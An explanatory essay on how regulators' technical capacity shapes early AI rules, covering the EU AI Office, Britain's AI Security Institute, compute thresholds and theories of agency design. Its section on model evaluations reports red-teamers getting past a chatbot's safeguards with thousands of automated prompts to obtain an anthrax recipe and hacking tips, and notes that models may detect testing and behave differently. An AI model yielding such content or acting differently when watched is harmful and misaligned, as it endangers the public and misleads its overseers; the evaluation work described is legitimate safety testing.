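# Technical Capacity of Regulators When AI Rules Are First Framed

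## What technical capacity is and when AI rules are first framed

In August 2026 the European Union began enforcing its rules on advanced AI models. The safety unit of its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, had about 40 people. Britain had by then built an institute for testing such models, with more than 100 technical staff, but had passed no statute on advanced AI.

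The European number comes from a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower number for the unit. The British number comes from the AI Security Institute itself.

Technical capacity means the staff, skills, tools, computing power and access that let a public body test technical claims for itself. A regulator without it can still write rules and levy fines, but it has to get its facts from someone else, usually the firms it regulates. The question is whether the capacity a government has when it first writes rules for a technology still shapes those rules long after the original staff have left.

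### The parts of technical capacity

A regulator's technical capacity includes its staff, who are not all engineers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists officials, lawyers, auditors and specialists in the fields where AI is used, as well as the technical workforce. The main difficulty is getting them to work on the same case. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) examines sandboxes, schemes in which a firm tests a system under a regulator's supervision, and finds that authorities have to combine technical, regulatory and fundamental-rights expertise in one judgment. If the staff cannot understand the technology, firms may stop trusting the scheme.

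Whether an agency can hire those people depends on its pay and hiring powers. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Most agencies have less flexibility. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists fixed government pay scales and long hiring timelines as obstacles, so an agency with money for fifty specialists may still fail to hire them.

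Technical capacity also includes computing power and the software to use it. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, and it publishes Inspect, a tool that outside researchers can also use to test AI models. Someone also has to decide who may use the computers and for what. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that regulators could hold down the cost of testing by automating it, provided the automated tests are good enough.

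Access to the models is a separate matter. A tester may have only the chat window that any customer has, may get a model before release, or may learn how the developer trained it. The British institute gets many models before release, but it is unclear how much further its access goes. The institute describes "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies differ in what they share, or if "development approaches" covers less than it seems to.

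The last part is legal and contracting skill. An agency needs people who know which document to ask for and can defend the request if the company objects. It also needs people to manage the work it pays others to do. Specialists in public administration use the term "intelligent customer" for a public body that knows enough to specify, supervise and judge the technical work it buys. The British institute has more than £15 million to give out in research grants, and it can spend it well only if its staff can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

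### What a model evaluation is

Much of this capacity is used for model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, or of what its safeguards prevent it from doing. The testers pick a question, such as whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. They write relevant tasks, run the model on them many times and score the answers. Then they compare the score with a baseline, such as the score of an earlier model or a human expert.

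The New York Times watched four experts test a chatbot's safeguards at a session of this kind in London. They asked it for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it declined. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. To test capability, the institute set models a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

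Testers who get the recipe have shown that the safeguard fails, but those who don't have shown only that their own team could not get it with the methods and hours it had. The same red team (a group that plays the attacker) needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and a team with only one afternoon might have passed it as safe. So the size and skill of the testing staff affect what the test finds, as well as how many tests the agency can run. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem the institute studies.

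A test score is also not enough to judge how dangerous a model is. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* notes that many existing evaluations focus on eliciting a model's capabilities, often as a benchmark score. It argues that to audit the companies, governments need their own, broader set of tests that covers each part of the chain leading to harm. The companies will always do much of the most advanced testing themselves.

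### Capacity and legal authority

Legal authority is what the law allows a body to demand, forbid or punish. A body can have either legal authority or technical capacity without the other.

The AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their products. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover, as Stan reported. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A lawyer can draft such a request, but it takes someone who knows how developers build and test models to notice what a company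 has left out of its answer.

Britain has the reverse arrangement. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but says it "is not a regulator". Companies cooperate voluntarily, so nothing guarantees that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when the institute's assessment is worse than the company's own.

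Technical skill and legal rights to information can partly substitute for each other. A skilled team may get access that no law requires, because companies want its findings, and a legal duty to disclose saves an office with few staff some investigative work. Both substitutes are limited, because companies can withdraw access when a finding becomes expensive for them, and disclosures are of little use to an office that cannot check them.

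### Who does the checking

Four kinds of body appear in arguments about AI rules, and they differ mainly in whether anyone has to obey them.

- A regulator makes or enforces binding rules. In the EU this means the AI Office for general-purpose models and, for most other AI systems, national market surveillance authorities, which check products once they are on sale.
- An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. Some people want to keep it that way: the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the British institute should be independent and technical and should not become a regulator.
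- A standards body writes technical specifications and methods that firms may adopt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.
- An outside evaluator is a company, non-profit or university group that tests models or audits developers and belongs to neither the regulator nor the developer. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, is one.

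These distinctions are less clear in practice because governments delegate. A standard is voluntary until a law refers to it, and the AI Act relies heavily on standards and codes of practice to specify its general duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, worry that industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the constraints. American finance has an older version of this arrangement, in which an industry body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, develops a code for part of the market under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brookings' 2023 essay *The three challenges of AI regulation* proposed something similar for AI. A new agency would identify a problem, a mixed group of experts would draft a code of conduct, and the agency would approve or edit it line by line before enforcing it. That review would be of little use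 unless the agency employed people who could tell when a provision was too weak.

### The decisions made at first framing

First framing is the period when a government first decides what an AI rule covers, how officials will measure it and who checks compliance. It can last for years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models only late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount, and left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and is arguably still in first framing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a list of ten gaps in November 2026, and most of them are decisions that lawmakers would have to make in a first AI statute.

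Put together, the European and British material gives roughly this list.

- Scope: which products, firms or activities the rule reaches. Most of the AI Act's duties fall on "high-risk" systems, meaning safety components of certain regulated products and systems for eight listed areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice.
- Definitions: what counts as an AI system, an incident or an acceptable level of harm. Missing definitions of acceptable harm stand first among the committee's ten gaps.
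- Thresholds: the point at which duties begin.
- Evidence: what developers must hand over. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have them notify the government before a major training run, describe their physical and computer security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests.
- Checking: whether the developer's word is enough and, if not, whether the state's own staff or an outside evaluator tests the claim.
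- Triggers: which finding or event allows officials to act, and whether they may then halt a release or only ask for changes.

A legislature can make these decisions without engineers, but it will struggle to foresee where they will fail. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on an unstated assumption that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human oversight, fit that assumption badly. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Agents came into wide use only after lawmakers had finished the text, so even a larger technical staff might have missed them.

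### Compute thresholds as an example

The compute threshold is the clearest case of a framing decision that depends on what officials can measure. It is a rule that applies to a model once the computation used to train it passes a set amount, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the figure that has emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny.

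The calculation is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

Suppose a developer runs 25,000 chips and each completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations after ten million seconds, or about 116 days. An official can check such a total against chip purchases, electricity use and the developer's logs without running the model.

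Under a capability threshold, by contrast, duties begin once a model can do something specific, such as carry out a network attack unaided. This is much closer to what the public is worried about, but it requires an agreed test, people who can run it well, and access to the model. Together, these are most of the parts of technical capacity, and a government that lacks them has good reason to count operations instead.

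Weak technical capacity is only part of the reason regulators use compute thresholds. A duty to notify the government before a training run has to depend on something the developer knows in advance, and a model can't be evaluated before it exists. Officials with excellent test teams might therefore still want a compute threshold for this purpose.

Training compute is only a proxy for danger. Developers also make models more capable with better algorithms, or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, and a count of training operations does not measure either. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number, and they mention a model's user count as another possible measure. Updating the number is fairly easy,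 but replacing the measure takes staff who can design a new one and defend it against companies that have organised themselves around the old one. A government that chose compute because it could not test models may therefore be unable to replace it.

### Three views, and a weak and a strong claim

That possibility is one version of the view that the expertise an agency has when rules are first framed shapes its approach for decades. Two other views compete with it. One is that law and politics decide what an agency does, and expertise can follow once the agency has the powers and the money. The other is that a government can buy the expertise it needs from outside evaluators and does not need to build much of its own.

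People confuse a weak and a strong version of the first view. The weak version is that early capacity influences the rules, and the strong version is that it fixes them, so that later governments cannot realistically change the approach they inherit.

Some of the supporting arguments are about early choices in general rather than regulators' technical capacity. Bommasani and colleagues argue from the early history of the internet that early design and governance choices can create lasting path dependence, in which each choice makes it harder to change course later. Brookings argues that the first government to write rules defines the discussion for all the others, as the EU did with its data protection law. Both may well be right, but an early choice can come from a minister, a lobbyist or a court as easily as from an agency's technical staff.

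To support the weak claim, a case has to show that officials with different skills or tools would have written a different rule. To support the strong claim, it must also show that the agency kept its approach after its staff, its budget and the technology had all changed, and while a workable alternative was available. A case does not support the strong claim if the agency kept the old rule because it still worked, or if the legislature refused to reopen the statute.

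## The view that early expertise shapes regulation for decades

People who hold this view start from the fact that a law does little until someone carries it out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026), a think-tank paper on government reform, argues that when agencies cannot run the programmes Congress creates, laws are only expressions of intent. Those who stress early expertise add that an agency's first staff turn the general words of a statute into forms, tests and job descriptions that everyone who comes later has to work with. If the first staff could check very little, their successors inherit rules designed around that limit.

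Sociologists made the general version of this argument long before anyone wrote an AI law.

### Founding conditions and imprinting

In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe asked how society affects the internal workings of organisations. He noticed that organisations of one kind tend to appear in bursts, when the money, skills and laws they need become available. Founders use what is available at the time, and the structures they create can last a very long time. When he wrote, house building was still organised into separate craft trades, much as it had been before factories existed, while industries that arose later had large offices and professional managers.

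Stinchcombe suggested that an old form might survive because it is still the best way to do the job, because traditions and vested interests protect it, or because the organisation has no competitor that would drive it out for being worse. The lack of competitors matters a lot for regulators. A country usually has one aviation regulator, for example, and no rival takes over its work if it is badly run. An old form that survives because it still works best doesn't support the strong claim.

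Later writers called this imprinting, a term from biology for the way a gosling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik gave the standard account in *Imprinting* (2013). An organisation goes through a short sensitive period in which its surroundings affect it unusually strongly. It takes on features that match those surroundings, and it keeps them even after the surroundings have changed a great deal. All of these conditions must hold, so an agency that hired lawyers in its first year and still employs mostly lawyers thirty years later is a case of imprinting only if its work has changed so much that one would now expect it to employ people with other training.

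Marquis and Tilcsik also allow for more than one sensitive period, since a crisis or a merger can open a new one. This is a large concession when applied to regulators, because a disaster might give an agency something like a second founding, with different people and a bigger budget, and the first founding would then matter much less.

*Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) studied from the inside a social venture whose founders left soon after setting it up. The remaining members passed on the founders' imprint from below, and the venture took on new layers under later leaders. The original imprint lasted, but its function and expression changed. This is a single case, and the venture was not a regulator. But if agencies behave similarly, an AI office could keep its first compute threshold for thirty years and end up using it for something else,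 such as deciding which companies get a questionnaire. The agency's approach could therefore change even while the threshold stayed in place.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Imprinting theory explains why early features might last, but not why they would be bad. To explain that, people usually cite David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies control technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his 1980 statement of the problem. While a technology is young, society can control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

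Together, the two ideas make a fairly strong case for hiring early. Governments make their most lasting decisions about a technology when they know least about it, so learning sooner is very valuable. An agency that can test models may learn in its second year what another agency learns from an accident in its eighth. But even a large team of engineers can't find every effect in a laboratory, because some appear only when millions of people use a product.

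The dilemma also seems less severe than Collingridge suggested. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often did catch up. Control worked well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with an engine that emits known gases. It also worked well in nuclear power and aviation, where a manageable number of facilities or standard designs allowed several layers of safety. Advocates of control often lost the first round or two but won later, once the harm had grown and remedies had become cheaper, which weakens the case that the first round decides everything.

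It is less clear how far this should reassure AI regulators. The same article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, a description that seems to fit general-purpose AI. But the largest training runs take place in a few data centres, which is closer to the nuclear case.

Collingridge mostly advised keeping options open and making decisions easy to correct. Genus and Stirling point out that he also wanted to make experts less dogmatic. This complicates the case for early expertise, because a well-staffed office can also entrench a bad approach if its experts are sure enough of it.

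### Rules built around what staff can measure

This is a general reason to expect early choices to last. The claim that an agency's expertise is what lasts also needs a mechanism, and the most direct one is measurement.

Suppose a new AI office has plenty of lawyers and two engineers. It needs a trigger for its rule that it can defend when a company disputes it. The staff choose a count of training operations because they can check it. They write a reporting form, companies set up the accounting to fill it in, and the office hires people to read the forms. Ten years later, a new director asks why the office doesn't test models instead and learns that none of the staff has ever done so.

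The United States has already seen the early stage of this pattern. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI measured a model's compute as the sum of pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, in which developers refine it. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training then made up 90–99% of the total, and more compute fairly reliably meant a more capable model. Developers now also rely on other methods, such as distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and synthetic data, which can use a lot of compute that the rules often leave out.

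*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that better algorithms would weaken the link between any fixed compute threshold and risk, and they have. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that starts at that number would miss them. The EU's lower threshold has the opposite problem of covering too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

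President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025, but its figure of 10²⁶ has lasted longer. The figure appeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, an American rule on chip exports, as Kumar and Manning note, and California used it again in SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. So an early measure can outlive the text that introduced it. But legislators can copy a number without an agency's help, which makes this poor evidence that staffing was the reason. It is also too soon to know whether the measure will last for decades.

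### Firms that have paid to comply

A company that has spent money on meeting a rule has a reason to want it kept. It has hired compliance staff, bought tools and learned what officials will accept, and a new competitor has to pay for all of that before it can sell anything. If officials propose a different measure, the established company would lose part of its investment and its advantage over the competitor, so it sends its engineers to the consultation to explain why the change is impractical. An agency with few engineers of its own can't easily tell whether they are right, and it may decide that the old rule is good enough.

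Incumbents can also help create such a rule. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief on how AI regulators could acquire knowledge, gives the example of the big credit-rating agencies, which lobbied American regulators for an official designation that kept competitors out.

AI developers have started to make this kind of investment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, describes safety frameworks in which a developer lists in advance the capabilities it would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training build a biological weapon. To test for such a capability, a developer can have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. These tests need specialists, volunteers and time. If a government made one of them a legal standard,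 the companies already running it would have little reason to support switching to another.

It is unknown whether large AI developers would defend a rule because they had already paid to comply with it. There is no good example of this yet, though the rules may be too new. The ordinary theory of lobbying predicts instead that companies will try to weaken any rule that costs them money. The two predictions differ when a regulator proposes to replace a measure with an equally strict one. If large developers object, they are probably protecting what they have already spent.

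### First hires

An agency's first employees write the job adverts for the next ones, interview the candidates, train the newcomers and choose the software. People tend to recognise skill most easily in work that resembles their own, so an office that begins with product-safety lawyers will probably hire more of them and get better at reviewing documents. After a few rounds of hiring, its pay grades and career paths suit lawyers, and a good machine learning researcher can't see a future there.

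Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, began with researchers who run experiments. Each test its staff write in Inspect, the institute's own software, makes it slightly more natural to write the next one there. Even so, its methods stayed open to change in at least one case. Standard evaluations limit how much compute an AI agent may use, and in March 2026 the institute published results suggesting that modest limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks. Its evaluation scientists then ran frontier models with much higher limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that this changed the models' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast the frontier appeared to move.

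This supports the view in that an office founded on document review would probably never have run that experiment, so the first hires seem to matter. But it also counts against the view, because the staff found and corrected for a fault in a standard method of their own field, so what they passed on was partly a habit of checking methods. A government that wants an agency that can revise its views might look for that habit in its first hires.

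Little direct evidence supports this mechanism in AI, because nobody seems to have traced who hired whom at an AI regulator. Turnover is also a problem, because if specialists leave for industry after two years, their influence should fade quickly unless the tools and pay grades preserve it.

### Information capture

Information capture is a regulator's dependence on facts supplied by the firms it regulates. The American legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) used the term for a different problem, in which firms gain control over a rule by sending officials far more information than they can process. Von Knebel's brief covers both problems. A company can bury a regulator in complex material or share only the evidence that suits it, and the effect is much the same on an office that can't judge the material. The brief also finds that understaffed regulators depend more on industry, and that borrowed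 expertise can deepen this dependence over time if the regulator builds none of its own.

An agency regulating AI without tests of its own would probably ask developers how to track progress, and they would suggest a measure and provide the first figures. The agency would write its rule in terms of that measure, and after a few years it would have a series of figures that begins with the developers' data. Switching to another measure would break the series. New staff would learn to interpret the original measure and could ask good questions only about the things it covers.

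Developers are already proposing the measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, starts from the premise that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power, and it gives Anthropic's figures. Two months later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text before its later training. He suggested that each company set limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only when it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve and a list of drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later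 stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.

This technical exchange is useful, but both participants work for AI developers. A government could join in only if it employed someone who could say which measure is better and had the data to support that answer. The companies' figures could still be right. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would help, but the company would still decide whether to grant it.

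The British work on compute limits shows why an agency benefits from running its own tests. An office that accepted a score from a standard evaluation would have underestimated the agent, even if the developer had reported the score honestly.

### Huber and McCarty's model of weak agencies

These four mechanisms are plausible, but they don't show how much capacity matters or why politicians who see the problem wouldn't just fix it. The political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty studied this with a formal model in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004). Their companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, applies the same idea to the United States, and the formulas below come from that version.

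A legislature can pass a law that sets lower and upper limits on policy, a president can veto it, and an official carries it out. Each has a preferred policy on a single line, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between that policy and the outcome. If no law passes, the status quo stays.

What makes the model unusual is that the official can miss:

outcome = a − ω

Here a is the policy the official aims for and ω is a random error. The error lies between −Ω and +Ω, and small errors are more likely than large ones. The average error is zero and the variance is Ω²/6, so Ω measures incapacity. Ω might be large because the official can't control subordinates, because of corruption, or because the staff aren't competent.

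After the official acts, the courts or legislative oversight move the outcome to the legislature's preferred policy with probability γ, and the president moves it to his own with probability β. If the outcome of the official's action breaks the law, someone also detects this with probability γ, and the official receives a penalty δ. Because politicians see only the outcome and not the official's aim, an official who tries to obey the law and misses can be penalized, while one who ignores it but happens to produce a legal outcome is not.

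This is why low capacity weakens the incentive to obey. To obey, the official has to aim away from the policy he prefers, and what he gets in return is a smaller chance of breaking the law. If his errors are small, a short step towards the legal limit reduces that chance a lot. If they are large, the same step hardly changes it, so he may as well aim closer to what he wanted anyway. As long as the expected penalty γδ is fairly small, the furthest that any law can move his aim is

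maximum shift = γδ ÷ [2(1 − β − γ)Ω]

Since Ω is in the denominator, an official whose errors are three times as large will move a third as far.

### The model with numbers

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose the legislature and the president both want AI developers to test each new model for 10 weeks before release. Developers now test for 8.5 weeks, which agency officials think is enough. Let β = 0.3, γ = 0.2 and δ = 15. Then γδ = 3 and 2(1 − β − γ) = 1, so the maximum shift is 3/Ω.

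| Illustration | Precise agency | Imprecise agency |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible error (Ω) | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Variance of the error (Ω²/6) | 0.67 | 6 |
| Furthest a law can move the agency's aim | 1.5 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| Best aim a law can secure | 10 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Politicians' expected loss with a law | 0.33 | 3.5 |
| Politicians' loss without one | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Half the time a court or the president steps in and imposes 10 weeks, so the politicians lose nothing. The other half of the time they lose the variance plus the square of the gap between 10 weeks and the agency's aim. For the imprecise agency, the expected loss is therefore half of 6 + 1, or 3.5. Without a law they lose 1.5², or 2.25. They will therefore pass a law if the precise agency would carry it out, but not if they have only the imprecise one, although they want the same policy in both cases.

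Most of the imprecise agency's 3.5 comes from its errors, which Huber and McCarty call the efficiency effect. Only 0.5 comes from its weaker incentive to obey, the compliance effect. But the compliance effect probably matters more for what lasts. When politicians consider amending an existing programme, the same agency runs both the old version and the new one, so its errors count equally against both. Its reluctance to obey still makes reform less attractive.

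Stricter wording doesn't solve this. The imprecise agency aims at 9 weeks if the law requires 9, but at about 8.9 if the law requires 10, because the target is so far off that extra effort improves its chances less. Huber and McCarty conclude that politicians have to give weak agencies more leeway, and that detailed statutes make sense only for capable ones.

### Why politicians might not fix a weak agency

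In the model in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform*, politicians would always prefer a capable agency, even one whose officials disagree with them. Yet the paper concludes that where capacity is low, politicians have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or the other institutions that good policy depends on, such as the courts.

The illustration shows one way this could happen. Suppose the government pays for training that cuts the imprecise agency's largest error from 6 weeks to 5. The expected loss with a law falls to 2.49, which is still worse than the 2.25 expected without one, so there is still no law. At 4 weeks the loss would be 1.61 and the law would pass. A government that expects to lose the next election may never pay for the whole improvement, and the first half achieves nothing by itself. Tougher courts don't help much either. If the penalty rises by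 a fifth, a law can move the precise agency's aim 0.3 weeks further, but the imprecise agency's only 0.1.

This result appeals to people who think early expertise matters, because it means a government can see the problem and still rationally leave it alone. But the model concerns polities with weak bureaucracies in general. It includes no founding date or passage of time, so it doesn't show that the founding years are special. In the model, an agency that was excellent for twenty years and then lost its staff would behave just like one that never had any.

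The model also fits an AI regulator only loosely. The EU and Britain have fairly strong civil services that are short of one kind of specialist, and they can move people and money from elsewhere. The companion chapter assumes that officials and politicians know equally well which policies will work, whereas an AI office's main difficulty is that it may not know. The model includes no companies, so it does not cover information capture.

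A newer model by Sisak and Swank (2026) comes closer to explaining why weakness might last. In it, officials put effort into a proposal if they expect politicians to adopt it, and politicians adopt proposals they can't judge themselves if they trust that officials have done the work. Trust and effort can sustain each other, as can distrust and lack of effort, so two similar governments could stay in very different positions for a long time. A strong founding staff might start a new agency in the better position, as might a minister who takes its advice seriously from the beginning.

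## The view that law and politics decide and expertise can follow

Before an agency hires anyone, a legislature or a minister has decided how many people the agency may employ, what it can pay them and what it can demand from companies. The political view holds that those decisions explain most of what the agency later does, including much that people credit to its staff.

The theory behind this view is mostly American and took shape in the 1980s. Until then, many scholars had treated agencies as powers in their own right that Congress could barely control. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, describes how later writers came to see an agency's structure as something legislators choose, and so as something that needs explaining. Howell and Lewis (2002) point out that presidents also have a large say over which agencies exist and how they work, even before appointing anyone or proposing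 a budget.

### Procedures that favour some interests

Politicians who set up an agency can't foresee most of its decisions, and they don't have time to watch it. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that politicians rely on procedure instead. The winning coalition may not know which policy it will want in ten years, but it knows whose interests should count. So it writes rules on who gets notice of a decision, who can submit evidence and how easily a court can overturn the result. The agency then makes each decision under roughly the same pressures that produced the law. If the favoured groups change their minds, the agency's decisions change too, without a new law.

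Staff and money are among these tools. An agency that can produce its own information depends much less on well-organised interests than one that can't. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, lists the size of an agency's staff relative to its responsibilities among the details politicians can use to control outcomes. A coalition that wants industry to keep its influence could therefore deliberately bring about information capture by giving a new regulator a broad remit and very few analysts.

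The burden of proof may matter even more. American law requires a drug company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, a company could sell a new chemical unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that it was hazardous. McCubbins wrote in 1999 that, apart from imminent dangers, the EPA had not been able to regulate any of the 50,000 chemicals the Act might cover. The comparison is imperfect because there are far more chemicals than drugs, but more chemists would probably have been of limited help to the EPA under that law.

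An AI statute has to settle whether developers must show that a model is safe or officials must show that it is dangerous, and the answer affects how much technical capacity the regulator needs. Officials mainly check evidence in the first case but have to produce it themselves in the second.

It is less certain that procedures reliably help the groups politicians want to help. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), Balla studied a reform of how Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the people the reform was meant to benefit. Gersen also reports the objection that procedures control an agency only if the coalition gave clear guidance and designed the procedures to last, and if courts reliably enforce them. Legislators writing a first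 AI law may be unable to give clear guidance.

### Why politicians can't easily restore a bargain

Politicians could in principle pass another law if an agency departs from what they agreed. McCubbins and colleagues show why this often fails. Their model has two policy dimensions, but a hypothetical example with one is enough to show the idea.

Suppose there is no rule on testing AI models before release, so the required testing time is zero. The House wants 12 weeks, the Senate 8 and the president 4, and each can block a law. The president will accept anything below 8 weeks, because 8 is as far from his preferred 4 as zero is, and the three agree on 6.

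The agency then interprets the law so loosely that developers need only 5 weeks. The House and the Senate object, but the president prefers 5 to 6 and vetoes any correction. Any outcome between 4 and 12 weeks would survive in the same way, because every change would make at least one of the three worse off.

If the agency goes further and requires only 2 weeks, all three want to correct it, but they may not get back to 6. The president's alternative is now 2 weeks instead of zero, so he will accept nothing above 6, and the new compromise will probably be lower than the old one.

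McCubbins and colleagues find this pattern in American air pollution law. Congress passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1970. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the EPA, and in 1972 a court held that the agency also had to stop air from getting much worse in places where it was still clean. The EPA had decided against such a rule, but it issued one in 1974. The House and Senate then argued over it for two years, and the law they passed in 1977 differed little in substance from the EPA's rule.

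So an approach can last because politicians are deadlocked, whether or not the agency's staff are capable. In this case the approach came from a court that had overruled the agency. But early expertise could still matter. An agency's first interpretation of a vague law may survive for a long time if it falls within the range where politicians block each other, and the founding staff often write that interpretation.

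### Agencies designed partly by their opponents

McCubbins and colleagues assume that the coalition wants its agency to carry out the bargain. The political scientist Terry Moe was more pessimistic. His main claim in his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* was that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter.

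Moe argues that the interest group that wins a new agency usually has to compromise with the group that opposed it, and that the opponents use the compromise to weaken the agency. They ask for many chances to appeal and delay, for formal assessments that officials must complete before acting, and for staffing rules that let politicians interfere. An opponent of an AI regulator might accept a broad statement of its mission, which would get most of the publicity, in exchange for a low ceiling on staff pay and a right to contest every test result.

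The winners do some of the damage themselves. They know they may lose the next election, so they protect the agency with rigid mandates and procedures they would never choose on technical grounds. Moe found both kinds of harm in OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. Labour unions burdened it with awkward rules that forced it to act, and business got the agency's responsibilities split up.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission shows how a law can keep an agency from using its own experts. According to McCubbins, Congress made the commission contract with outsiders to write its safety rules, but the commission could not afford the contracts. Only groups willing to pay for the work themselves took part, mostly consumer organisations and testing bodies sponsored by manufacturers. In 1981 Congress went further and required the commission to give trade associations a chance to write voluntary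 standards.

Constraints of this kind can last a long time. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 still sets the basic rules for how American agencies make decisions. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, by McNollgast (1999; the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast), tries to explain why it passed when it did. In 1940 President Roosevelt vetoed a bill to restrain the agencies that ran his New Deal programmes. After he died in 1945, his party expected to lose the presidency, and by then it had also appointed many of the judges. Procedures that made policy hard to change now protected the New Deal, so its supporters voted for them. Many legal scholars think instead that the Act mostly wrote down what courts already required. On either account, the technical skill of the agencies' staff had little to do with the Act's passage.

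Moe's theory probably fits some countries better than others. It relies on opponents having enough votes to demand concessions, which is common in Washington but less so where one party controls both the government and the legislature. *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), also by Moe, emphasizes the other possibility, that the winners impose an agency that suits them and the losers have to live with it. A British government with a large majority could build a strong AI regulator if it wanted one, so a weak one would reflect the government's own priorities more than its opponents' demands.

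Politics can also remove capacity later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *USDA Reorganization* argues that the farm lobby backed a restructuring of the US Department of Agriculture because it would make the department's bureaus more responsive to the lobby. If that is right, the bureaus lost an ability they once had, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of imprinting.

### Politics as the cause of both staff and rules

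All this raises a problem for anyone who looks at old agencies and concludes that their first staff shaped them. The early-expertise view assumes this chain of causes:

founding staff → first rules → lasting approach

The political view has two arrows coming from an earlier cause:

political bargain → founding staff

political bargain → first rules → lasting approach

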